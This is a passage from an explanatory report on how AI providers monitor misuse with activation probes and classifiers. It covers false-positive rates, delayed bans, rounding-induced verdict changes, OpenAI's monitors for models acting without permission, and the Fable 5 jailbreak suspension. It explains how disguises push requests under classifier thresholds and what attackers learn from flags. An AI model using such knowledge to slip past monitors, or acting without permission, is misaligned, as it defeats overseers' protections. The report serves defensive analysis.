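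The errors cluster among people whose work resembles misuse. The probe that Google selected for Gemini flagged 6.71% of legitimate security questions, so a security professional who asked 100 of them could expect almost seven flags. An automatic ban after five flags would shut out people who defend computer systems. The provider needs someone to review these cases, or a way to approve such users in advance.

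OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company restricts accounts it considers higher-risk without closing them. For these accounts, the model refuses a broader range of security requests, and the monitoring systems use more context. OpenAI also looks for abuse after conversations have ended.

Delaying enforcement limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose he sends 1,000 different prompts in a week, and the provider records the flags without showing them, then closes his account at the end of the week. He knows at least some prompts raised flags, but not which ones. To get a separate verdict on each, he might need 1,000 accounts. But any harmful answers reach him before the provider acts, so delay is a poor choice when a single answer could do serious damage.

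To investigate past use, a provider has to keep records. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company requires customers of this model to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can study and stop jailbreaks. If a provider discovers a new jailbreak, it can search the stored traffic for others who have used it. Anthropic acknowledges that the policy hurts it with customers.

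The published campaigns provide little evidence of how well these measures work. Anthropic counted weaknesses in its filters, and the British tests used accounts that couldn't be banned. An attacker with an ordinary account would face obstacles that neither campaign measured.

### When the same request gets a different verdict

A monitor's output can also change for reasons unrelated to the attacker. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it handles together, so the same prompt can produce slightly different activations.

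In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (September 2026), Khatri measured how probes are affected by the number of requests in a batch and the precision of the calculations. Khatri used three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and trained 768 probes to classify the sentiment of film reviews or detect spam. The models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling could not cause any differences.

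When the probes read only the prompt, 0.076% of their verdicts changed between the two runs. At the twentieth token of the answer, 2.8% changed. Most of those changes occurred because the runs had produced different text. A tiny rounding error sometimes changed which token was most likely, and the rest of the answer then differed too. Where the two runs had produced different tokens, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where the tokens matched.

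With bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, changing the batch size changed the output of a quarter of the runs within the first twenty tokens. With 32-bit numbers, it changed none of the tokens and none of the 201,960 verdicts.

A probe lost about as many detections as it gained, so its overall accuracy at the twentieth token changed by only 0.31 percentage points on average, although the share of individual verdicts that changed was nine times as large. Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts case by case. In a red-team test, this means a provider should keep the exact text of a successful attack, because if it sends the prompt again, it may get a different answer and wrongly conclude that it has fixed the weakness.

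These results suggest that rounding alone gives an attacker little help against a monitor that reads prompts. But Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because they run at low false-positive rates on harder cases. The batches were also small for a commercial service. The same changes in wording would also reach a text classifier that reads answers, but the study tested only probes.

### What providers disclosed in 2026

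By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were using activation monitors against misuse. OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber abuse to the safeguards around GPT-5.6 and built on them for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* does not give the classifiers' design or the share of attacks they miss.

The figures OpenAI publishes mostly measure the model's own refusals. On a set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers used in production, so they cover only one layer of protection. The refusal rate doesn't measure how many of the remaining attacks those classifiers would catch. If they caught 90% of the attacks that got past Astra's refusals, 0.85% of all attacks would succeed. If they caught half, 4.25% would.

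The card uses a demanding measure for attackers who adapt over several turns. The model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. A model that resisted each attempt 99% of the time, independently, would resist all of 100 attempts only 37% of the time. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers that differed from those used in its training. A similar test with the classifiers switched on would provide much more evidence about the monitors.

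OpenAI also uses activation monitors during training and internal use of its models, to detect models acting without permission. OpenAI describes classifiers that read activations at every generated token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute and examine the model's actions and available reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. That is fast enough for an investigation but too slow to stop an ordinary chat answer before the user reads it.

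According to the security company NeuralTrust, Anthropic guards Claude Opus 5 against cyber misuse with a probe-first cascade like the one in its earlier production system. Anthropic also relaxed its rules to let anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, but the safeguards still block the same work on compiled programs for users Anthropic hasn't approved.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that after the change, the rate at which safety classifiers triggered on one benchmark fell from 42% with Fable 5 to 5% with Opus 5. Anthropic permitted more kinds of work at the same time, so the drop doesn't show that its monitors got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

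Activation monitors are cheap, so their adoption is not evidence that they are harder to evade than text classifiers.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* identifies the order as an export control directive from the Department of Commerce. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

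The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says it repeated the work with other models. It reports that several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

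Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This safety margin helps against attackers who disguise harmful requests. Suppose that clearly harmful requests score at least 10 and a disguise lowers any score by 3. With a threshold of 9, a harmful request that scores 10 drops to 7 and gets through. With a threshold of 4, the system still blocks it, and the disguise helps only with requests that would otherwise have scored between 4 and 7. According to Anthropic, the Amazon bypass was of this last kind and got help that the classifiers blocked only as a precaution.

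Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. This shows that a provider can respond to a known bypass in less than three weeks. But the 99% figure applies to one fixed technique, and Anthropic doesn't report how the new classifier performs against attackers who adapt to it. The company also acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

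Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in showing that the bypass was minor. Anthropic says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. It doesn't say whether the Amazon researchers got past a probe, a text classifier or both, so we can't use the incident to judge which is harder to evade.

The dispute was largely about how to measure how serious a jailbreak is. In its weapons campaigns, Anthropic compares an answer with what the same model would write without safeguards. By that standard, a jailbreak that recovers the full answer is a complete success, even if other public models would give the same answer to anyone who asked. But Anthropic defended Fable 5 by comparing its jailbroken answers with what other public models would write.

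With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has begun drafting a common scale that would rate a jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works on
- how little skill and effort it takes to use in an attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

A universal jailbreak that took months to develop would score high on the second point but could score low on the last until someone published it. Publication could then raise its severity overnight without any change in the model or its monitors.

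Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in the successor model, Fable 5.1. Because this model is better at cyberattacks, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin. The classifiers still raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they trigger more often than those on Opus 5.
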